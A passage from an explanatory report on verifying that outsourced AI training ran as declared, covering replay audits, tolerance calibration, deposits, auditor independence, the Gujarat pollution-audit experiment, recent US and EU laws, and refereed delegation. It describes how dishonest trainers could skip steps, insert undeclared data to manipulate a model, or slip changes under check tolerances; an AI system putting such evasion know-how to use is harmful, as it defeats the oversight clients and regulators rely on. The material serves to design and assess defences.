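$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

where the loss is the model's error and the held-out examples are texts that the trainer did not use. Suppose that before some interval, the average held-out loss is 3.0 and the loss on one training example is 2.9, so $M$ is 0.1. If the interval uses that example, the two losses might fall to 2.98 and 2.5, and $M$ jumps to 0.48. In experiments with GPT-2 and with models of up to a billion parameters from the Pythia family, $M$ was highest on average at the checkpoint directly after the interval that used the data. Checkpoints that the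 trainer made up would not show this pattern.

The same measurement gives an upper limit on how much of an interval's data the trainer skipped. By definition, 10% of the held-out examples fall in the lowest tenth of held-out jumps. Suppose only 2% of an interval's own examples fall that low when the trainer has used all of them. If the trainer skips half, the skipped examples behave like held-out ones, and the figure rises to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. The auditor divides this 6% by 10% and concludes that the trainer skipped at most 60% of the data.

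This only requires running the model on a few examples per checkpoint, so the auditor can test every interval and save the more compute-intensive replays for suspicious ones. The whole procedure can take as little as 1.3% of the training computation. But Choi and colleagues accept that any check using so little computation is almost certain to miss a change to a few data points.

The memory test also gives little evidence about data the trainer added, because a model can memorise the declared examples and undeclared ones in the same interval. In the OVIG experiments, the researchers made targeted changes as large as a given check would allow. With the memory test as the only check, 86% of the changes succeeded, the same proportion as with no check. Su and colleagues compared the checking rules in isolation and did not rebuild the full Proof-of-Training-Data system, which could also have replayed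 the affected intervals.

### How close a match has to be

An auditor whose GPUs differ from the trainer's will not reproduce the trainer's checkpoints exactly, so it has to decide how large a difference to accept. Too small a tolerance makes it reject honest runs (false rejections), while too large a tolerance lets dishonest runs pass.

SciCheck shows how this can go wrong. The auditor replays a segment of 50 steps, measures the distance between its final weights and the trainer's, and divides that by how far the weights moved during the replay. An honest segment scores close to 0. If the trainer skipped the segment and left the weights unchanged, it scores 1. To set the tolerance, Nguyen and colleagues replayed segments of the auditor's own honest training and multiplied the largest error by ten.

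The resulting tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 across auditors for an image classifier whose GPU routines did not repeat exactly. In one dishonest run, the trainer had stopped a segment after 35 of its 50 steps. The auditor happened to sample this segment and measured an error of 0.58, but the run passed because the auditor's tolerance was 0.65.

Otherwise, the results mostly agreed with the formula. When a tenth of the run was fabricated, at most 35% of runs should have passed a replay of ten segments, but 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of model. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed, and with 50% fabricated, none did. The complete system, which also examines gradient statistics that the trainer reports, rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the image classifier and none for the other two types of model. The statistics did not help detect fabricated runs, since a forger can copy them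 from genuine training.

Verifying a run with SciCheck takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as retraining the model, because the auditor trains a complete reference model to calibrate the checks, but replaying the ten segments takes less than a second and a half. The models had at most 500,000 parameters.

OVIG uses a more sensitive comparison. After replaying an interval, the auditor has two sets of final weights, its own and the trainer's. It computes the gradient for each set on the same batch and measures how much the gradients differ for each weight. Su and colleagues compare gradients because some operations in a training step, such as limiting the size of an update, can shrink the traces that a deviation leaves in the weights.

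To set the tolerance, someone runs a short stretch of honest training on several types of GPU and records how the results differ. Su and colleagues used nine NVIDIA models and one from AMD. They recorded a profile of the differences, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum, because a single distance can hide a large change to a small number of weights. They multiplied the profile by three as a safety margin. An interval passes only if its differences stay below this enlarged profile at every point. A short calibration is enough because honest differences are largest early in training and shrink later.

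Without the safety margin, this check rejected at most 0.43% of honest intervals across tests on language, image and image-generation models. Su and colleagues then added the margin and applied tolerances calibrated for one task to another. In the worst case, a tolerance calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a general instruction dataset.

The check caught every shortcut in the intervals it examined: leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision, and altering the input data. On average, these shortcuts produced differences more than 700 times the tolerance. Targeted changes small enough to stay within the tolerance never altered the model's answer, even though Su and colleagues had chosen inputs on which the model was already close to giving a different answer.

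A check that simply measures the distance between weights did much worse than OVIG's check on long intervals. On the language model Qwen3-4B, no manipulation succeeded against the distance check when every interval was a single step, but 19% succeeded with intervals of 200 steps and all succeeded with intervals of 2,000. Rounding differences build up over longer intervals even when the training is honest, so the distance check needs a larger tolerance, which also allows larger manipulations. OVIG's check stopped every manipulation at every interval length tested.

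These tests cover the kinds of deviation the researchers thought of. Su and colleagues limit their claim to deviations visible in the gradients and exclude direct tampering with the optimizer's internal values.

### False rejections add up

An audit of many intervals can reject many honest runs even if each honest interval rarely fails. If honest intervals fail independently with probability $f$, an audit of $q$ intervals rejects an honest run with probability $1-(1-f)^q$. With 25 intervals, 2.5% of honest runs fail if $f$ is 0.1%, and 24% fail if $f$ is 1.1%. Su and colleagues assume that no more than 0.5% of honest runs fail, which at 25 intervals requires $f$ to be no more than about 0.02%. A client who switches to a new dataset would have to calibrate again before relying on that rate.

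Checking more intervals raises both the chance of catching a dishonest trainer and the chance of accusing an honest one. The auditor can reduce false accusations by replaying a rejected interval on a second type of GPU, but this helps only if the hardware caused the original mismatch.

### What OVIG costs

OVIG's main overhead estimate is for fine-tuning about 25 million parameters of Qwen3-4B over a million steps. The run has 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, and a committee of five auditors checks 25 of the intervals. The estimated overhead is 14.3% of the computation needed for unverified training, not counting the calibration. Su and colleagues extrapolated this figure from shorter measurements on one type of GPU.

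The trainer has to store 46 GiB of checkpoints and related data, compared with 90 TiB if it kept a checkpoint for every step. Su and colleagues calculate that logging rounding decisions for an exact rerun would take more than a thousand times as much storage as their method.

Long intervals between checkpoints save storage but make some deviations harder to catch. Suppose the trainer fabricates 10,000 consecutive steps, or 1% of the run. With intervals of 2,000 steps, 5 of the 500 intervals are false, and an audit of 25 intervals has a 23% chance of finding one. With intervals of 100 steps, 100 of the 10,000 intervals are false, and an audit of 500 has a better than 99% chance, although it replays the same number of steps. The shorter intervals need twenty times as many checkpoints. They also double the added computation, to 28.9%, because the auditors load and check many more files.

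The committee decides by majority vote, so the client has to trust at least three of the five auditors. The client must also trust whoever calibrated the tolerance. Each auditor can see the training data and weights for the intervals it checks, which the trainer may object to.

### Looking for suspicious steps

ReplayAudit needs no tolerance because it requires the auditor to use the same type of GPU and the same software as the trainer. In tests that trained only a small add-on to models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit.

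Making the software deterministic and keeping the records lengthened each training step of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4% with texts of 512 tokens and by 49.9% with texts of 2,048. Record-keeping accounted for less than one percentage point of the increase. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured a slowdown of only 1.6% at the longer length, for a model of the same size on different GPUs. The slowdown from determinism evidently depends a great deal on the hardware and software, so a client should ask for a measurement on the trainer's own system.

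ReplayAudit also tries to make each check more useful by focusing on steps that look unusual. For every step, the trainer reports the loss and how far the weights moved, and commits to these figures with the rest of the record. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual their figures are and uses about 80% of its checks on the top 15% of steps, or fewer checks if that is enough to cover the whole group. It spreads the remaining checks over the rest of the run. Only the replay determines whether a step passes, so an unusual figure does not count as evidence of cheating.

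Xia and colleagues tested this on a 100-step run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of selecting a false step, then timed audits of that size.

| Planted deviation | Random checks | Guided checks | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
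| Weight update skipped in 5 steps | 37 | 46 | +38% |

The ranking worked well for the wrong learning rate, which makes the weights move unusually far. It failed for skipped updates. None of the five ended up in the top group, so the 15 checks there found nothing, and the auditor needed 31 more among the remaining steps. Xia and colleagues chose the number of checks knowing which deviations they had planted, which a real auditor would not know. The trainer also supplies the figures used for the ranking and has an incentive to make them look ordinary. An auditor can use the ranking as an extra, but it should make enough purely random checks to reach its target even if the ranking is useless.

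The experiments also show that checking a few steps can take longer than their number suggests. The auditor has to start each check from the last checkpoint before the step, and sometimes has to replay the preceding interval as well. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted three deviations in a 100-step run and drew ten steps to check. The auditor found a false report at the eighth of these and stopped. By then it had replayed 34 steps, and the audit had taken 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. Part of this time was spent loading the model, which would take up a much smaller share of a longer run.

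### Replaying on the trainer's own machine

In the systems described so far, the auditor needs its own GPUs and sees parts of the weights and data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the replay to the trainer's own computer, where a program monitors the run and writes a signed certificate.

At every update, the program records a hash of the batch, a hash of the optimizer's internal values, and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update. To make the fingerprint, it multiplies each weight matrix by a much smaller fixed matrix and hashes the result, which is fast enough to do at every step. Liu and Sharma prove that changing only a few weights always changes this fingerprint. The program then uses a random number derived from the record to decide whether to replay the update. It replays 1% of updates, each immediately after it happens.

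The client can check the finished certificate on an ordinary processor. Because the certificate covers the data in every batch, a client with access to the training data can also check whether a given text was used or left out. The client's evidence that the recorded batches are the ones the trainer used comes from the replays.

Liu and Sharma trained complete language models from scratch, with up to 2.02 billion parameters, splitting the larger ones between two GPUs. For the largest, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. OVIG's cost estimate and the ReplayAudit tests are instead for fine-tuning a small part of a model.

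If the auditor replays a random 1% of updates, the chance of catching at least one of $b$ false updates is $1-0.99^b$. That chance is about 95% for 300 false updates but less than 10% for ten. Liu and Sharma report that detection is almost certain for the amounts of false data that earlier research found necessary to corrupt a model. But they spread the false data evenly over the run, and the same amount packed into a few updates would be much harder to catch.

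The client registers a single attempt for each run and treats an abandoned attempt as a failure, to stop a trainer from repeating a dishonest run until the checks miss every false update. Liu and Sharma add that such a trainer would need about 100 complete training runs on average, which would be impractical. Their estimate does not hold for small changes, because a trainer with one false update would escape the replay 99% of the time on its first attempt. Protection against repeated attempts therefore depends on the registration rule.

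The system also depends on the program that signs the certificate, which runs on a computer the trainer controls. Its makers scrambled its code to stop the trainer from extracting the secret keys inside. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy its code into another program, or modify it without breaking the certificate. They call this an engineering assumption. A trainer that extracted the keys could sign a record of a run that never happened, and the client couldn't tell. Their formal analysis also allows for a cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly, but the speeds they report are for the scrambled version.

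This may be good enough for a public ranking of research models, the use Liu and Sharma have in mind, because few researchers would spend months breaking the program to gain a few places. It seems too weak for a regulator dealing with a large company or a foreign government.

### When a deposit deters cheating

A spot check that catches a deviation only one time in twenty can still keep a trainer honest if the penalty is large enough. Before training, the trainer pays a deposit to a neutral party and loses it if it fails the audit. Let $p$ be the chance that the audit detects the deviation, $g$ what the trainer gains if it escapes, and $L$ what it loses if it does not. On average, cheating brings in $(1-p)g$ and costs $pL$, so it does not pay if

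$$pL > (1-p)g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad L > g\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At $p = 0.05$, the loss must be more than 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the gain. A trainer that could gain 2,000 dollars by cheating on the start-up's order would have to risk losing more than 38,000 dollars. Xia and colleagues calculate that the required ratio falls as the number of false steps rises. If the auditor checks ten steps in a run of 200, the loss must exceed 19 times the gain for one false step, 3.4 times for five and 1.45 times for ten.

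This calculation assumes that a trainer gains nothing if the audit catches it. If it cheats by skipping work, though, it has already saved the money. An audit can also wrongly punish honest trainers, which makes honesty less attractive. Su and colleagues take both into account. Let $R$ be the fee, which the client withholds after a failed audit, $s$ the cost the trainer saves by cheating, and $\eta$ the chance that an honest run fails. Compared with cheating, honesty costs the trainer $s$ but lowers its chance of losing both the fee and the deposit from $p$ to $\eta$. If the trainer has no other motive, honesty pays when

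$$(p-\eta)(R+L) > s$$

With $p = 0.05$ and no false rejections, the fee and deposit together must exceed 20 times the savings. This rises to 22 times at a false-rejection rate of 0.5%, and to 167 times at 4.4%, the rate SciCheck had for its image classifier, because an honest trainer is then almost as likely to fail as a dishonest one. If the false-rejection rate $\eta$ reaches $p$, no deposit is large enough.

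False rejections also make honest work more expensive. A trainer with a 38,000-dollar deposit and a 0.5% chance of losing it unfairly loses an average of 190 dollars per order, and also risks not getting its fee. It will probably pass this cost on to the client.

More checking allows a smaller deposit. Su and colleagues calculate the amounts for an example run with intervals of 2,000 steps. If the auditors check 1% of the intervals, their work costs about $1 and the trainer needs a deposit of $2,436. Checking 5% costs about $6 and reduces the deposit to $493, while checking 15% costs about $19 and reduces it to $181. Saving on checking makes little sense in this example, but for a very large run, where checking another 5% could cost millions, the client might prefer a larger deposit.

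A trainer that cheats repeatedly is more likely to be caught. If it cheats on every order and has a 5% chance of failing the audit each time, it has a 95% chance of failing at least one audit within 59 orders. If clients share their audit results, the trainer risks its future income as well as the deposit. The formulas above leave out this possible loss of income.

These calculations only work if the client knows roughly how much the trainer could gain and can realistically collect the money. Small trainers may be unable to deposit 19 times the possible gain, which would leave the business to large companies. A trainer could also dispute the verdict in court, particularly if the audit relied on a tolerance that somebody had to choose. Xia and colleagues note that they have not tested their system with real deposits.

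Deposits work least well when the trainer's motive is not money. A political group that wants to influence pupils through the start-up's tutor may regard the deposit as part of its budget, and a government that hides military training from a treaty partner is unlikely to be deterred by any sum. Threats such as prison sentences or the loss of a licence deter only people a court can punish. Against such a trainer, a 5% chance of detection means a 95% chance that the manipulation succeeds, and the client can improve those odds only by having the auditor replay nearly the whole run or by using another method.

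## Who appoints and pays the auditor

A replay helps the client only if the auditor carries it out and reports the result honestly. The client can't watch the auditor's computers any more than it can watch the trainer's. An auditor may skip the work, or may conceal a fault it finds to please the trainer. Withholding the trainer's Merkle root from the auditor guards against an auditor that skips the work, but not if the trainer wants a clean report and passes the root to the auditor.

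### What makes an auditor neutral

If the trainer chooses the auditor, it will prefer one with a reputation for finding no faults, and auditors who want work have an incentive to earn that reputation. If the start-up chooses, the trainer has reason to worry, because a start-up that wants to avoid its bill benefits from an auditor who finds faults. A regulator or an industry body could choose the auditor for both.

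Whoever chooses the auditor, a fee fixed in advance is safer than one the trainer can withhold when it dislikes the result. The fee also has to cover the work. An auditor paid $5,000 for a replay that needs $20,000 of computing will be tempted to skip most of it.

The auditor should send its report to the start-up and the trainer at the same time, because a trainer that receives it alone can hide an unfavorable report and order another. An auditor generally owes its duty of care first to whoever hired it. If the trainer ordered the report and it is wrong, a start-up that relied on it may therefore find it hard to claim damages unless a contract gives it that right.

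Even an auditor whom the client picks and pays can depend on the trainer. It needs the trainer's records and may also need computing resources. It may also hope for later work from the trainer, a much larger company than the client. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in which OpenAI's models had taken part. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news article posted by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to a model from the same family, which OpenAI provided for free. OpenAI could have made the work much harder by refusing, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased.

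Checking a large training run would cost far more. At the trainer's costs, 400,000 dollars would cover replaying 0.4% of a 100-million-dollar run, or four intervals out of 1,000. If a tenth of the intervals were false, four random replays would have a 34% chance of finding a false one.

### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the clearest evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors.

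Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules already required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator strike off auditors for false reports. Yet factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

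The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The usual system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how well an auditor's readings agreed with these repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

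Towards the end, the researchers also ordered back-checks at some factories under the usual system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories as above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. For particles, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

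Under the new system, that share fell by 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued. For airborne particles, 39% of the auditors' readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared the same firm's readings under each system and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one. So even if the new system attracted more honest auditors, that does not explain the result.

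About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in waste water and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a factory slightly above the limit had little reason to change. Part of the average difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

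The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure each one's effect separately. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But money alone probably doesn't explain the auditors' honesty. The researchers estimated that travelling to a factory and taking the samples cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the figures, while the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 rupees more than the worst-paid. Auditors may also have feared losing their certificates or their place in the scheme.

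### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries. But the conflict of interest is the same when a trainer hires its own auditor, and back-checks should work better for training than for pollution. A chimney's dust emissions vary from day to day, so an engineer who gets a different reading ten days later can't be sure that the auditor's figure was wrong. A committed training record does not change, so if two auditors report different results from a deterministic replay of the same interval, a referee can determine which is wrong.

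A regulator could also test auditors with known faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person monitoring reports it. For training, the regulator could prepare a record with a false interval and send it to the auditor as if it were an ordinary order. An auditor who reports that every interval matched has either skipped the work or lied. This only works if the auditor can't distinguish the test from a real order.

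Random assignment is harder to copy. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were active in the two regions, but few organisations could replay even a small part of the largest training runs, and several of those compete with the trainer. A lottery would also stop the trainer from rejecting an auditor it doesn't trust with its weights. The trainer could be allowed to exclude candidates with a documented conflict of interest before the draw, but with only three or four candidates this would give it back much of its choice. The start-up's fine-tuning job is an easier case, because many more firms could rent the GPUs to check it and the original Llama weights are public.

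Trainers could finance a central fund through a levy on the computation they sell. A flat fee like the one in the Gujarat experiment would not work, because the cost of an audit depends on how much training the auditor replays. The levy would also raise prices. Auditors in the experiment earned nearly twice the usual fee, partly because the usual fee was too low to pay for a real audit.

Better auditors can't help with training runs that nobody submits for audit. In each year of the experiment, between a quarter and a little over a third of the factories in each group filed no report, for reasons that ranged from having closed to choosing to risk the penalty. The new system did not significantly change that share. A regulator enforcing a limit on computation would also need some other way to find undeclared training runs.

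Honest reports would also achieve little without a regulator willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the factories at least once. A trainer that expects no consequences from a failed audit has as little reason to change its behaviour as a factory just above the pollution limit had.

### What current laws require

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). These developers usually train their own models. Earlier laws in California and New York relied mainly on developers' own disclosures, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the outside audit as a shift from transparency to verification.

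The Illinois law SB 315 requires audits starting in January 2028. The requirement applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, that had more than 500 million dollars in revenue the previous year. The state's attorney general can seek up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and up to 3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Even a 3 million dollar penalty is at most 0.6% of a covered developer's yearly revenue.

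California followed on 9 September 2026 with two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates an official designation, "independent verification organisation", for expert auditors. AB 1405 requires anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI rules to join a new register. The table draws on a summary of the Illinois law by the technology vendor Carahsoft and on the California texts in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

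| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | The law regulates auditors and adds no new audit duty |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer hires it | The assessed company may pay, but not according to the result | Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as a conflict of interest |
| What does the auditor examine? | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Risks of a system or model in operation | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
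| Who receives a report? | The public and the state; the published report is redacted | The state receives a yearly report on the auditor's methods and funding | The audited company |
| What can happen to a bad auditor? | It may have no financial interest in the developer; the fines described above are for violations of the act | The state can suspend or end its designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |

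Neither California law requires an auditor to check that a training run matched its declaration or to measure the computation it used. In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The framework's subjects include catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor would probably examine training records only if the developer made promises about training in its framework. A developer could therefore add undeclared data to a run and still pass the audit if it had made no promises about that data.

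California's AB 1405 has more detailed rules on conflicts of interest. Auditors may not evaluate their own work, and a firm may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the company within the past 12 months. An individual auditor may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the final law does not, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later still has a reason to be lenient.

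The legislature also reduced the legal value of a favourable audit. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. The enacted law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. This seems wise while developers can choose and pay their auditors, because a company would look for the auditor most likely to issue a certificate that shielded it from damages.

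Unlike the Gujarat experiment, the new laws leave the main source of bias in place: the audited company can still pay the auditor. Neither California law provides for random back-checks or any other test of whether the auditor did the work. AB 1405 lets the state investigate a registered auditor after someone reports misconduct, and it protects an auditor's employees who come forward. Registration and the threat of removal resemble the safeguards Gujarat already had when 29% of its audit readings were falsely reported as compliant, though California's version may work better.

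In the European Union, the regulator has more control over who checks models. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Providers must document the computation used in training and notify the Commission when it passes a threshold, 10²⁵ operations under the original act. But providers report this figure themselves, and the act does not require anyone to confirm it by replaying the training.

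### How much assurance a report gives

A client should know how thorough the audit was before relying on a clean report. Accountants have standard terms for this. In an examination, they gather enough evidence to give an opinion with reasonable assurance. In a review, they do less work and give only limited assurance. They can also carry out a list of agreed procedures and report the findings without an overall opinion. AB 1405 lets licensed accountants follow their profession's existing standards when they audit AI companies. Other registered auditors must describe the audit's limits, including anything in scope that they did not assess and any important gaps in their access.

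An auditor that replays training can give a more exact report than a general statement that the trainer "complied". It could say that it replayed 29 of 1,000 intervals, drawn at random after the trainer had committed to its record, and that this gave a 95% chance of finding a fault if at least a tenth of the intervals were false. The start-up would then know how much the check could have missed.

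Nobody can calculate such a probability for an audit of safety policies. An auditor may read every document and interview many employees without knowing what proportion of possible violations this would uncover. The audits in the Illinois law are of this kind, so their reports will depend much more on the auditor's competence and honesty.

### Why have an auditor if a proof is possible?

An auditor can check whether the declared data was fit for use, which a cryptographic proof can't establish. An auditor who reads the start-up's teaching material may notice the wrong chemistry answers, ask where they came from, and find out whether the start-up had permission to use the texts. The auditor can also judge whether a model's declared purpose is plausible. For example, a regulator might want to know why a supposed school tutor was trained on thousands of texts about software exploits, and a mathematical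 proof wouldn't show the reason.

If a silent hardware fault might have caused a mismatch, an auditor can check the machine's error history and talk to the engineers before deciding whether it looks accidental. An auditor inspecting a data centre may also find undeclared computers, whereas a proof covers only the run the trainer produced it for.

Another argument for using an auditor is that it can be held liable. If its report is false, it can lose its registration, and a court may order it to pay damages. A start-up that relied on faulty proof software might find that nobody had accepted responsibility for the code. But damages come after the harm, and a small audit firm could not compensate everyone affected by a widely used model. The Illinois law also gives private individuals no right to sue under it, as Carahsoft notes, so they would have to rely on contracts or other laws.

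Auditors can lie or be careless, which is the main argument against relying on them. Even after the reforms in Gujarat, about one reading in twenty was falsely compliant. A well-designed proof system is far less likely to accept a false claim, and its result doesn't depend on who paid for the check. But that low probability of error applies only to a narrow claim, and replays by several auditors can make an honest mistake or a bribe much less likely to go unnoticed. For the procedure claim alone, a proof would be stronger evidence if the trainer could afford to produce it.

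Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce raised a different objection, telling a legislative committee that an auditor register was premature because AI auditing lacked objective standards. She warned that audits of uneven quality would create distrust. Citizen Portal also reports that Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition testified for the bill, saying that businesses would not work without audited financial statements and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI systems. Financial auditors, however, work with accounting rules that took decades to develop. Bennett's objection is strong for questions on which competent auditors could disagree, such as whether a company manages catastrophic risks well, but much weaker for a deterministic replay, where the auditor only has to check whether the results match.

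Some clients may be unable to agree on any auditor. Two rival governments that limit each other's training runs would each distrust an auditor from the other side, and perhaps one from a third country. Each could appoint its own auditor, but would then have to let its rival's auditor examine its models and training data. For military systems, it would almost certainly refuse.

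## Comparing the results of two training providers

A client that can't agree with the trainer on an auditor can order the same training from two companies and compare the models they deliver. If the models have the same hash, either both companies did the job correctly or both made the same wrong model. If the hashes differ, at least one company cheated or made a mistake, and a referee has to determine which.

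The client could instead hire a third company and accept whichever model two of the three agree on. As Dong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (2017), checks of this kind usually need at least three copies of the work, which triples the price. If two companies agree on the same false model, the client will also accept it and the honest company will look like the cheat.

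### One honest provider is enough

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) replaced the vote with refereed delegation, which gives the client the correct result as long as one provider is honest, even if all the others return the same false result. As in the verification game between trainer and auditor, the referee compares hashes to find the first step on which two providers differ, repeats only that step and rejects any provider that got it wrong.

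Suppose each provider independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest. With three providers and a vote, the chance that at least two are dishonest is 2.8%. With two providers and a referee, the chance that both are dishonest is 1%, and the client pays for one fewer training run.

The three researchers' later journal article, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gives a protocol in which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the computation. It also describes a prototype, Quin, which checked ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

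### How Verde narrows down a dispute

A single step of a Windows program changes a few bytes, but a training step changes the whole model. With 32-bit numbers, the weights of the start-up's Llama-70b take up 280 GB, and Adam, a common optimizer, stores another 560 GB. A referee that had to repeat one training step would therefore need at least 840 GB of memory, more than ten 80 GB GPUs provide.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) narrows a dispute between providers first to one training step and then to one operation within that step. Each provider saves evenly spaced checkpoints during training, because hashing the model after every step would take too long. Hashing the weights and optimizer state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 15 seconds.

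Suppose a run has 8,000 steps, each provider saves 20 checkpoints, and the two runs first differ at step 5,130. Both providers send the referee the hashes of their checkpoints, which are 400 steps apart. The hashes match up to step 4,800 and differ at step 5,200. Each provider loads its checkpoint from step 4,800 and repeats the next 400 steps, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. These match up to step 5,120 and differ at step 5,140. Each provider then repeats those 20 steps, hashing the result of each one, and the referee sees that they agree on step 5,129 and disagree on step 5,130. In total, each provider repeats 420 steps, or 5.25% of the run.

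With $N$ checkpoints per level, the repeated share of the run is at most

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N^2} + \frac{1}{N^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

which is 5.3% for 20 checkpoints and 1% for 100. More checkpoints need more storage. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 20 sets of weights fill 640 GB and 100 sets fill 3.2 TB, and saving Adam's values as well triples both figures.

The second search covers the many smaller operations that make up step 5,130, such as multiplying two matrices or adding a gradient to a weight. The output of one operation is the input of others. Both providers repeat the step and record each operation's type, the sources of its inputs, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. They send the referee a hash of each record in an agreed order. The checkpoint's hash is the root of a Merkle tree over these records, so the referee can confirm that neither provider has changed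 its account since the first search.

The referee finds the first operation on which the providers differ and asks both for its full record. The next step depends on how they differ.

| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The kind of operation, or how it connects to others | It looks up the operation in the model the client specified |
| An input | It checks which provider's input matches the source: the last agreed checkpoint, the training data or an earlier operation |
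| Only the output | It computes the operation itself |

The referee has to do some of the training computation only when the disagreement is about an output. It can split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces that each need a few dozen megabytes of memory. Arun and colleagues estimate that settling a dispute about one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The start-up could act as its own referee on an ordinary computer.

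If a provider added political texts to a batch, the referee would catch it because the input would not match the client's data. If a provider skipped the last tenth of the run and passed on its old weights, the referee would catch it at the first skipped step. When more than two providers report different results, the referee can hold a tournament of two-provider disputes, which an honest provider always wins.

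### Adding numbers in a fixed order

Verde's search, like the search in an audit, works only if honest runs agree on every bit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote RepOps ("reproducible operators"), a library that makes different GPUs add numbers in the same order.

Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication. Each number in the result is a sum of products, for example $p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4$. RepOps always computes this as $((p_1 + p_2) + p_3) + p_4$, so the way the sum is split doesn't vary between GPUs. It still computes many sums in parallel, because the order in which separate sums finish doesn't affect their values.

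This causes little slowdown if there are enough sums to keep the whole GPU busy. Multiplying two matrices with 1,024 rows and columns produces over a million separate sums, but with 256 rows and columns there are only 65,536. RepOps took about three times as long as NVIDIA's standard routines for the smaller size. For large matrices, it took about 35% longer on NVIDIA's T4 GPU and 60% to 70% longer on the RTX 3090. RepOps also includes its own versions of functions such as exponentials, since different GPUs may compute these differently.

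Unlike the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, RepOps needs no log of rounding decisions. Arun and colleagues argue that fixing the order also works at lower precision, which would save memory and time, but the version they tested supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider. The start-up's job needs many GPUs, so the providers would also have to fix the order in which those GPUs combine their results.

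### What two runs cost

Each provider does the whole job at the reduced speed, and in a dispute each repeats a small part of it. If $k$ providers take part, $o$ is the slowdown from RepOps and each level has $N$ checkpoints, the total work in multiples of one ordinary run is

$$k\,(1+o)\left(1+\frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

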